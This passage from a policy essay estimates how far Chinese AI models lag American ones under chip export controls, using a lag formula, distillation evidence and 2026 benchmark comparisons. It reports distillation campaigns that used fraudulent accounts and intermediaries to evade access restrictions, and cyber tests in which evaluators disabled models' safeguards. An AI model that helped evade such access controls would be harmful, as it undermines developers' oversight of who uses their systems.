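Copying still takes time and chips. Even with complete instructions, a rival may need three months for a new training run, while the leader keeps improving. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to experiment.

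American and Chinese developers also learn from each other, but American secrecy makes the exchange less favorable to China. American companies can use the methods that DeepSeek publishes, while OpenAI, which described GPT-2's design in 2019, revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) acknowledges that such secrecy could greatly slow developers with small budgets. In its model, they still catch up eventually as long as some progress is shared.

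### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation is the most promising way around a chip shortage, because it makes use of compute that the leader has already spent. In the original technique, a "teacher" model gives a probability for every possible next token, and a "student" model learns to match them by minimizing

−Σ p(token) × log q(token)

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. This tells the student how plausible all the alternatives were, while ordinary text shows only the token that came next. A company using a competitor's model over the internet usually can't get the full list of probabilities. Instead it collects finished answers and trains the student to predict them like any other text, which people also call distillation.

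The student can learn a lot from relatively little text. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models using 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on one pass through those examples takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule, or about three weeks on a single H100. The trained student scored 72.6 percent on AIME, a high school math competition, compared with R1's 79.8 percent.

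But the student was already a capable model. Alibaba had pre-trained it on about 18 trillion tokens, 4,500 times as many as DeepSeek used for the distillation. A developer without enough chips for pre-training has to start from someone else's model.

Smaller student models also learn less. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5 percent on AIME, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Distilled models may do well on the tests their developers focused on but worse at other things, such as recalling facts. Reasoning well in many settings typically also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes more chips.

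Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. For narrow skills such as competition math, distillation can cut the compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more.

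Analysts who have already allowed for algorithmic efficiency risk counting distillation twice if they add it separately. Efficiency estimates usually include the student model's training compute but not the teacher's, so they attribute some of the gains from distillation to better methods. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

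### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that outsiders had distilled their models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese developers and its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. But he said they couldn't reproduce the models' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

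In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, the companies used intermediaries to evade geographic restrictions and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

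*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that China dismissed the claims. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US Commerce Department in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. AsiaOne published the Reuters investigation as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

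Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had become a mainstream industrial practice. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further. In the government documents, officials encouraged distillation but did not tell companies to use American models.

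The US official said the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The billions of tokens cited in the advisory are a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3, so they can't have replaced pre-training. American models' answers also don't explain how DeepSeek trained V3 efficiently on restricted chips. But the R1 example shows that a few billion well-chosen tokens can greatly improve a model's reasoning, so the quantities alone don't show how much the answers contributed. Measuring that properly would require training the same model with and without them. Until someone does, the evidence better supports calling the answers one factor among several in DeepSeek's progress than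 the main reason for it.

### What a chip restriction can reach

Chip export controls don't stop a rival from reading papers, downloading open models or subscribing to chatbots. They may even make distillation more attractive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team short of computing power can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it in training.

The restriction does affect what the rival can do next, since it needs chips to pre-train the student, run reinforcement learning and serve the finished model. It also makes good ideas harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in small experiments, so a developer that can't run large ones might discard it.

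American developers can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, or by keeping their strongest models for themselves and selected customers. Kratsios argued that companies that depend on distillation will find it harder to keep up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

An analyst might treat a tenfold compute gap as only three- or fourfold when the rival can freely query the model it is trying to match. If the leader keeps that model private, the full tenfold gap is the better starting point, and methods that work better with more compute could increase its effect.

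## Converting a shortage of computing power into months of delay

By the middle estimates above, the United States has roughly eight to ten times as much AI compute as China. The resulting delay depends on how fast compute and methods are improving. If together they improve tenfold a year in both countries, a tenfold gap in compute puts China one year behind.

### The basic estimate

Suppose the leader has R times the rival's compute. Compute grows g-fold a year in both countries, and both use the same methods, which get a times as much out of each FLOP every year. Effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, then grows by a factor of g × a each year. The rival reaches the leader's present level after T years, when

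(g × a)^T = R

Solving for T gives the lag:

T = ln R / ln(g × a)

For a tenfold gap with g = 4 and a = 3, the delay is 2.30/2.48 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. A g of 4 lies between the fivefold yearly growth of the largest training runs and the 2.6-fold yearly growth of the world's AI capacity. An a of 3 is near the low end of published estimates for improvements in methods.

The table varies these inputs. All the cases are illustrations, not forecasts.

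| Case | R | g | a | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 10 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| No shared progress in methods | 10 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Methods improve tenfold a year | 10 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Smaller gap | 5 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Larger gap | 20 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Rival's compute only doubles each year, after two years | 40 | 4 (leader) | 3 | 18 |
| Compute growth slows to 1.5-fold in both countries | 10 | 1.5 | 3 | 18 |

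The lag depends on the logarithm of R, so even a large error in counting chips changes it only modestly. Doubling R adds a little over three months in the basic case. The high and low counts of China's compute imply a US advantage of 4.5 and 17 times, or a lag of 7 and 14 months, respectively. Comparing Grok 4 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which took about a fiftieth as much training compute, gives a lag of 19 months.

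The value of a is harder to estimate. Epoch AI gives a range of 2 to 50, and the lag is 13 months if a is 2 but 5 months if a is 50. The future growth of China's compute is also very uncertain, since it depends on memory production, smuggling and how BIS treats rented chips.

Methods that the leader keeps secret count toward R, not a, because they increase the leader's advantage in effective compute and the rival gets nothing from them. If the rival learns every method six months late, the lag grows by 0.5 × ln a / ln(g × a) years, which is less than three months in the basic case.

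When the two countries' compute grows at different rates, there are two lags to calculate. Suppose the leader starts with ten times the rival's compute, and the leader's compute quadruples each year while the rival's doubles. After two years the gap is fortyfold, and the rival's models are where the leader's were 18 months earlier. But the rival will need about 25 months to reach the leader's current level, because its effective compute grows sixfold a year and the leader's grew twelvefold. Comparisons of existing models measure the 18-month lag, but the 25-month lag is a better estimate of when the rival will have what the leader has today.

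### How much of the lag comes from the controls

Since Chinese companies also have smaller budgets, an analyst who wants to estimate the delay that the controls cause has to compare the actual gap with the gap that would exist without them:

delay = ln(R with controls / R without controls) / ln(g × a)

If China's gap in computing power would have been threefold without controls, the controls account for about 6 of the 11 months of delay from a tenfold gap. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them.

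The same formula converts the cost factor k into time. A developer with a fixed budget that has to pay 2.6 times as much for each useful FLOP, as in the earlier example, falls behind by 4.6 months. The slower links in Nvidia's H800 raised the chip time a developer needed by at most 27 percent, which delayed it by little more than a month at most. Distillation shortens the lag. If free access to the leader's models reduces the effective gap from tenfold to three- or fourfold, the total lag falls to between five and seven months.

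### When growth slows for everyone

A limit on scaling makes a fixed gap last longer. In the last row of the table, the rival still needs ten times its current effective compute to reach the leader's present level, but getting there takes 18 months because compute grows only 1.5-fold a year.

The wait could be longer still, because progress in methods also depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard economic model of research:

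growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Here A is the efficiency of the methods and E is the compute available for experiments. The constant λ is how much experiments contribute, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of efficiency too. In the basic case, where g = 4 and a = 3, a drop in g to 1.5 would reduce a to about 1.4. The lag from a tenfold gap would then be 38 months.

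The same reasoning applies if only the rival's compute growth slows, as long as the rival has to develop its own methods. If its compute doubles each year while the leader's quadruples, its methods would improve 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, and after two years it would be 23 months behind instead of 18. The real effect is smaller because the rival can also use published research. Whitfill and colleagues also assume in their main calculation that compute limits research and that more researchers, human or AI, can't make up for a lack of compute.

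### A longer lag that may matter less

Time is only one way to measure the gap. A rival could be three years behind and still have a model that is nearly as useful, if the leader's models improved little in that time.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will happen. They compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both benefit from cheaper computing, which gives 1.4 times as much for the same money each year, and from methods that improve 2.8-fold. The leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year. The two developers' losses follow a fitted scaling law:

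L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is effective compute, and 1.7 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.

Both developers start with 10^20 FLOP and the same loss. The leader then pulls ahead, and under the formula the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 a little over three years later. The gap then shrinks because the leader has already removed most of the avoidable error, so extra compute helps it less and less, while cheaper computing and better methods still bring the meek developer large gains. After ten years the gap is about 0.09, even though the leader spends more than 300,000 times as much on training. The meek developer's lag in time, however, grows throughout and is almost five years by then.

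*Meek Models* concludes that export controls that restrict total compute may not be enough to keep frontier capabilities from spreading. It suggests that governments may have to regulate data, algorithms or research breakthroughs instead.

Its assumption that the meek developer gets the full benefit of better hardware fits export controls poorly, because the controls try to deny that benefit. If that developer's budget bought the same amount of computing every year and only its methods improved, the two developers would converge more slowly, with the gap in loss peaking at about 0.28 and still at 0.16 after ten years.

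A bigger problem is that a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in what a model can do. Suppose a task has a hundred steps, all of which have to go right. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes the task 37 percent of the time, while one that is right 98 percent of the time finishes it 13 percent of the time. *Meek Models* does a similar calculation with a standard knowledge test, and the leader's advantage lasts longer as the number of steps rises. The advantage still disappears eventually, but partly because the fitted curve levels off at 80 percent, a score that no model in the data had exceeded.

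The paper's argument also depends on all models learning to predict the same fixed body of human text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning or for models trained on text written by other models, because the developer then keeps changing what the model learns from. They also make an exception for competition, where a slight edge can decide who wins. They found that models that are cheap to use have quickly caught up with the best ones. For training, they had to use parameter counts as a stand-in for compute, and the data were inconclusive, with a gap that seemed constant or growing.

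Whitfill and colleagues give a reason to expect no convergence in the length of the tasks that models can do. They measure this length by the "time horizon", which METR, an organization that tests AI systems, defines as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes at a 50% success rate. They treat the time horizon as a power law in effective compute, so a tenfold compute advantage multiplies it by the same factor however much compute both sides have. If the leader's model can do tasks three times as long as the rival's can today, that ratio will be the same when both have a thousand times the compute.

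To test this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family were built with the same methods and differed mainly in compute. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizon across 30 data points, or 95 percent after adjusting for how well each developer had divided its compute between parameters and text. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, which could be an early sign of diminishing returns. The researchers don't consider the test decisive.

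A rival that is short of chips may train models that predict text almost as well as the leader's but remain well behind on long tasks. If a government is worried about AI agents that work unsupervised for days, the rival gains little from nearly matching the leader's loss.

### Where a shortage slows development

The lag formula treats compute as one quantity, but a developer divides its chips among several uses, and a shortage affects each differently.

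A shortage of computing power is easiest to see in the size of a rival's largest training run, but the rival can hide it by putting a larger share of its compute into that run. Suppose the leader uses 10 percent of its compute for its largest run, and a rival with a tenth as much compute uses 40 percent. The leader's run is then only 2.5 times as large, which corresponds to a delay of about four months for the rival, but the leader has fifteen times as much compute left for everything else.

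Much of that remainder goes to experiments with new model designs and data mixtures. A developer with fewer chips has to run fewer or smaller experiments, which Epoch AI expects to make new methods harder to find. The damage appears in later models, though a developer that can copy others' methods may avoid some of it.

Reinforcement learning needs chips mostly for inference, because the model has to write many attempts at each problem. This kind of training has probably contributed to the recent acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. A rival without enough inference capacity could therefore fall furthest behind in the areas where models are improving fastest.

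Reasoning models also generate training data for other models. *Ban the H20*, Somala's article for ChinaTalk, describes a loop in which a developer trains its basic model on a reasoning model's best answers, turns the improved model into a better reasoning model, and repeats. Each round takes a lot of inference. A Chinese developer can shorten the loop by paying for an American model's answers, as long as it has access.

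Inference for customers brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. A company that has to turn customers away grows more slowly, so over time a shortage lowers the rival's g as well as raising R. This matters less where a cap already limits how many chips the company can buy.

Using AI to do AI research may come to matter most. Somala points out that it needs chips both to run the AI researchers and to carry out the experiments they propose. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most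 of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

If only the leader gets such a speed-up and keeps the results to itself, it makes two years' progress in one. A rival that was 11 months behind would be 23 months from the leader's new level after a year, even if the ratio of their chips stayed the same. In practice Chinese developers also use AI in their research, so the difference should be smaller.

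It is unclear how much additional AI labor can speed up research before a shortage of chips for experiments limits progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that experiments limit progress. He still thinks such a limit could appear later, especially if the best new methods work only at larger scale.

### Why controls built around pre-training missed the rest

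The October 2022 rule targeted chips suited to large pre-training runs, which was reasonable when developers improved their models mainly by pre-training bigger ones. OpenAI released the first reasoning model almost two years later, and by then Chinese companies could buy the H20, which is poor at training but good at inference.

Inference often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. Somala reports that chips typically use only about 10 percent of their arithmetic capacity during inference, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training. Limiting chips' arithmetic capacity therefore removes capacity that inference often leaves idle.

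Old chips also stay useful for longer. The arithmetic speed of AI chips has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old might still deliver 60 to 70 percent of a new one's performance at inference. The A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese companies bought before the rules tightened kept much of their value for inference. Somala estimates that export controls usually take one to two years to have their full effect, and expects the delay to be longer for inference.

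Inference can also use chips that are scattered across the country. Somala cites an Alibaba researcher who said that many of China's supposed clusters of 10,000 chips were separate groups in different places. Such groups are poorly suited to pre-training a frontier model, but each can run complete copies of a finished one. For reinforcement learning, a developer could in principle gather the model's attempts at tasks from many small sites at one larger site that updates the model.

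Somala overstates what this means for the balance between the two countries. He suggests that China could run twice as much inference as the United States with a fifteenth of the hardware if its methods were 30 times as efficient. That holds only if American developers don't use the same methods, but they can use the ones DeepSeek publishes, such as a technique that cuts the memory a model needs for earlier text by more than 90 percent.

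The US government has since closed part of this gap by also restricting high-bandwidth memory. China's shortage of this memory now limits both inference and training, which makes it much harder to avoid the controls by moving from one to the other.

### A delay in one input

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the postponement "very substantial" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

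That is about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. During the delay, Anthropic can use its chips for experiments or reinforcement learning, and the postponed run can include whatever its researchers learn.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Lifland expects this shorter delay to have a larger effect. If Anthropic did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later in the group's forecasting model, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The wait recurs with every new model and slows the process by which AI improves AI.

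These delays are outputs of a model with wide uncertainty, and nobody has observed them, but the logic still applies to export controls. If a rule prevents one kind of work, such as very large pre-training runs, the rival can put its chips to other uses, and capability is delayed much less than the run. A general chip shortage is harder to work around, because moving chips to one use takes them away from another. The lag formula describes this general shortage, so it overstates the effect of a rule that restricts only one use.

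### What a lag of months is worth

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. At that pace, the basic case's 11-month lag equals about three doublings, so a rival's model would have a time horizon of a little over 3 hours. With an 18-month lag, or five doublings, the rival's time horizon would be about 50 minutes.

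The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A count of doublings is therefore a better guide to the gap between two models when both work on tasks of several hours than when one is limited to short tasks.

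Combining the 11-month lag with the 3.6-month doubling time is also a problem because they describe different periods. The values behind the lag, g = 4 and a = 3, describe growth over several years, and from 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled only about every 7 months. At that older pace, an 11-month lag means a threefold gap in task length. If progress has since sped up because of better methods that both countries share, then a is now higher, the lag falls to about 6 months, and the gap stays threefold. If the speed-up comes from research that the leader's own AI does and the leader keeps private, the rival's lag doesn't shrink, and a gap of eightfold or more is the better estimate.

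## Checking the estimate against the measured gap between US and Chinese models

The basic case put China 11 months behind, or five to seven if its developers can freely learn from American models' answers. Tests of actual models in 2026 put the lag at two to eight months. Some of that spread reflects real changes during the year, but much of it comes from the choice of tests and how analysts calculate the lag.

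### Counting months on a combined index

Epoch AI merges scores on many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index from 2023 to December 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months over that period, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Two models rarely have the same score, so the analyst has to decide which American model to count from. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 145.3 when it came out in late July 2025. The top American score had risen from 144.0 in late March, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 146.8 in mid-April, with OpenAI's o3. Qwen was four months behind if counted from Gemini and three if counted from o3. The preferred method in the essay *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* is to fit a smooth line to each side's models and measure the distance between the lines.

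The measured lag also grows each day until a better Chinese model is released. The best Chinese score in Epoch AI's data stayed at 145.3 for the rest of 2025, so by the end of December the same comparison with o3 gave a lag of more than eight months.

Epoch AI's latest figure on this index covers open-weight models, which can be downloaded and which many Chinese developers publish. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. But Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take seven months. The four-month lag and the 14-point pace can both be right if the frontier rose unusually fast just before the comparison. If the leader has sped up, it passed the rival's present level more recently, so the lag in months shrinks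 even if the gap in points does not. The 8-point average for 2026 is only slightly smaller than the 8.7 points that separated Gemini 3 Pro from the best Chinese model at the end of 2025.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent measurement, using the Progress Index, a scale that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time. Raschka compares each open-weight model with the first public closed model that scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the highest-scoring model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The lag was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters, and 52 days on October 23, when customers could first pay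 to use the model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

### Preferences and percentages

On a preference leaderboard such as Arena, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and the site turns their votes into ratings. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. These votes measure how much people like an answer. A voter can judge whether an explanation is clear but may not notice a mistake in a long program.

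Other comparisons give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 put it at 2.7 percent (Caixin Global, 2026). *Where Are They Now* (Kumar and Sahu, 2026) dates that figure to March 2026 and puts the gap in May 2023 at more than 30 percentage points. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 9 percent in May 2026 and a "record-low" 6 percent in June (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily gave about 3 percent, also as a record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). These figures can't all be on one scale, because Stanford's 2.7 percent in March was already below both later records.

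A percentage gap between ratings also depends on where the scale starts. If two models are rated 1,500 and 1,460, the gap is 2.7 percent, and under the usual formula people would prefer the stronger model 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 to both ratings leaves the preferences unchanged but cuts the gap to 1.6 percent. A gap measured in months is easier to compare with the predicted delay.

### Tests that developers haven't seen

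The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) used nine sets of tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It scored models with a method from educational testing, in which the chance that model i solves task j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − δj))

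where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. Because the formula works with odds, scores near 100 percent don't bunch together. On tasks of equal difficulty, going from 90 to 99 percent counts for as much as going from 50 to 92. V4-Pro's ability came out at 800 points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high.

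The difference between the two models depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Partly private | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 78% | 44% |

On the tests DeepSeek chose for its report, V4-Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. Developers may have trained on public test questions or very similar ones, which raises scores without improving the model much elsewhere. But the private tests also require different skills, so training on the questions may not explain the whole difference.

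CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls and would look better if the gap were large. But CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern in 17 sets of tests. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

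The size of the measured gap depends on the choice of test. In October 2026, four days after Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, to put 60 percent of the weight on private questions or hidden answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on the old version, and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, had scored 58. On the new version, the same two models scored 46 and 58, so the gap grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also gives more weight to long tasks that models carry out as agents, so the increase doesn't isolate the effect of privacy.

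By early December the gap had grown to 18 points. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that the best American score had risen by 7 points since the revision and the best Chinese score by 1, and that no Chinese model was in the top ten. But Chinese models don't trail on every private test. Yang's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent on FrontierCode 2.0 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7 percent. That test grades code by whether a project's maintainers would accept it.

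Cybersecurity tests show a similar range. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 narrow tasks. It found that the open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The lag was somewhat longer on simulated attacks that take many steps.

Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on Arena in July, but it trailed the strongest American models when AISI and CAISI tested it on harder work later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model had to exploit a flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser. The strongest American models took full control of the target in 20 of them on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the American models got to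 step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 to step 17. The two institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests and called the results preliminary.

### The cost of a task

Equally capable models can cost very different amounts to use. In July 2026, an average task on the Intelligence Index cost $0.94 with Kimi K3, $1.04 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 with Claude Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.04. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4-Pro cheaper on five of seven sets of tasks.

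The Chinese advantage has since narrowed or reversed. In early December, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points at $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. These costs depend on the price per token and on how many tokens a model writes before it answers. A developer can also sell below cost to win customers, so a low price doesn't prove that the developer has plenty of chips.

### The gap since 2022

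The table shows the measured gaps alongside the main changes in the controls. The sources use different methods, so only figures from the same source are comparable over time.

| Date | Controls | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First rule; the A800 and later the H800 remain legal | |
| May 2023 | | Over 30 percentage points (Stanford) |
| Autumn 2023 | A800 and H800 blocked | |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory restricted | DeepSeek V3: 9.8 months (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) |
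| January 2025 | | DeepSeek-R1: 130 days (Raschka) |
| April–August 2025 | H20 blocked, then licensed | 6–10 months on cyber tasks for most of the year (AISI) |
| January 2026 | H200 reviewed case by case | 4 points on the Intelligence Index (Huxiu) |
| March–April 2026 | | 2.7 percent (Stanford); 8 months (CAISI) |
| July 2026 | | Kimi K3: 95 days (Raschka); 4–7 months on cyber tasks (AISI) |
| October 2026 | | 3 points on the old Intelligence Index, 12 on the new |
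| November–December 2026 | License needed for large-scale rental | 93 days (Raschka); 18 points (Huxiu) |

The peak in December 2024 is less certain than it looks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches DeepSeek V3 with Claude 3 Opus, but SemiAnalysis found V3 almost level with GPT-4o, which would make the lag about seven months. R1, a reasoning model released less than a month after V3, was much closer to the frontier.

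Even so, the gap between US and Chinese models narrowed in most of the series that run from late 2024 or 2025 to mid-2026, while the gap in chips widened over roughly the same period. Kumar and Sahu conclude that America's hardware advantage isn't translating into better models. This seems at first to contradict the idea that the controls slow China down.

However, the predicted change is small. By the middle counts given earlier, American compute went from 4.8 times China's at the end of 2025 to 7.7 times at the end of 2026. In the basic case the lag should have grown by

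ln(7.7/4.8) / ln 12 = 0.19 years

or a little over two months. One release can easily hide that. Before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind on the old Intelligence Index. The new model cut this to 3, as She Zongming (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*.

The controls also took effect later than their dates suggest. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that American officials expected the 2022 rule to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017. Instead, Nvidia sold them the A800 and H800 for about a year. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China that year, though some of this was for chips with little use in AI. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it fourteen months after the United States blocked their sale to China. CSIS therefore treats DeepSeek's success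 largely as a delayed result of the weak first rule.

Chip stockpiles and the time it takes to build a model delay the effect of export controls, so the autumn 2023 rule should have begun to affect models around 2025. The effects of the April 2025 H20 ban would follow around 2026. The wider gap of late 2026 could therefore be an effect of the controls, but it could also come from American developers' recent acceleration, stronger defenses against distillation, or the timing of releases. Six weeks of scores on the new index aren't enough to separate these explanations.

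### What the measured lag implies about compute

We can also run the lag formula backward. If both countries' effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a lag of T years corresponds to an effective gap of

R = 12^T

An eight-month lag implies a 5.2-fold gap, a seven-month lag 4.3-fold and a three-month lag 1.9-fold. All are smaller than the eight- to tenfold gap in computing power. If the chip count is right, either China has made up for part of its shortage or the basic case uses the wrong growth rate.

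Faster growth in effective compute could explain the longer lags. For a tenfold gap to produce a seven-month lag, effective compute would have to grow 52-fold a year. With compute growing fourfold, methods would have to improve 13-fold, which is within Epoch AI's range. A four-month lag would require methods to improve 250-fold a year, far above that range. The shortest measured lags therefore need another explanation, such as distillation or tests that favor Chinese models.

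The formula is even less accurate for single models. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-235B-Thinking was trained with 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute, so the basic case would put it 22 months behind. It came out two weeks after Grok 4 and scored 2.2 points lower, which is about two months of progress at the frontier. Grok 4 used a lot of compute for what it could do, and the uncertainty in each score is larger than the difference between them. But an error this large suggests that the compute of one training run is a poor predictor of a developer's lag.

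### No China without controls

How much the controls delay China depends on how far it would have got with free access to chips, which nobody can observe. With a true lag of seven months, the controls delayed China by three months if it would have been four months behind without them, and by nine months if it would have been two months ahead.

Several other influences make it hard to work back from the measured lag to the effect of the controls:

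| Influence | Effect on the measured gap | Error if an analyst ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Chinese budgets | Widens it | Overstates the controls' effect |
| Beijing's limits on chip imports | Widen it | Overstates the direct effect |
| Skilled Chinese engineers | Narrow it | Understates the effect |
| Distillation from American models | Narrows it | Understates the effect of the shortage |
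| Unreleased American models | Make it look smaller than it is | Understates the effect |
| Tuning models to public tests | Usually makes it look smaller | Understates the effect |

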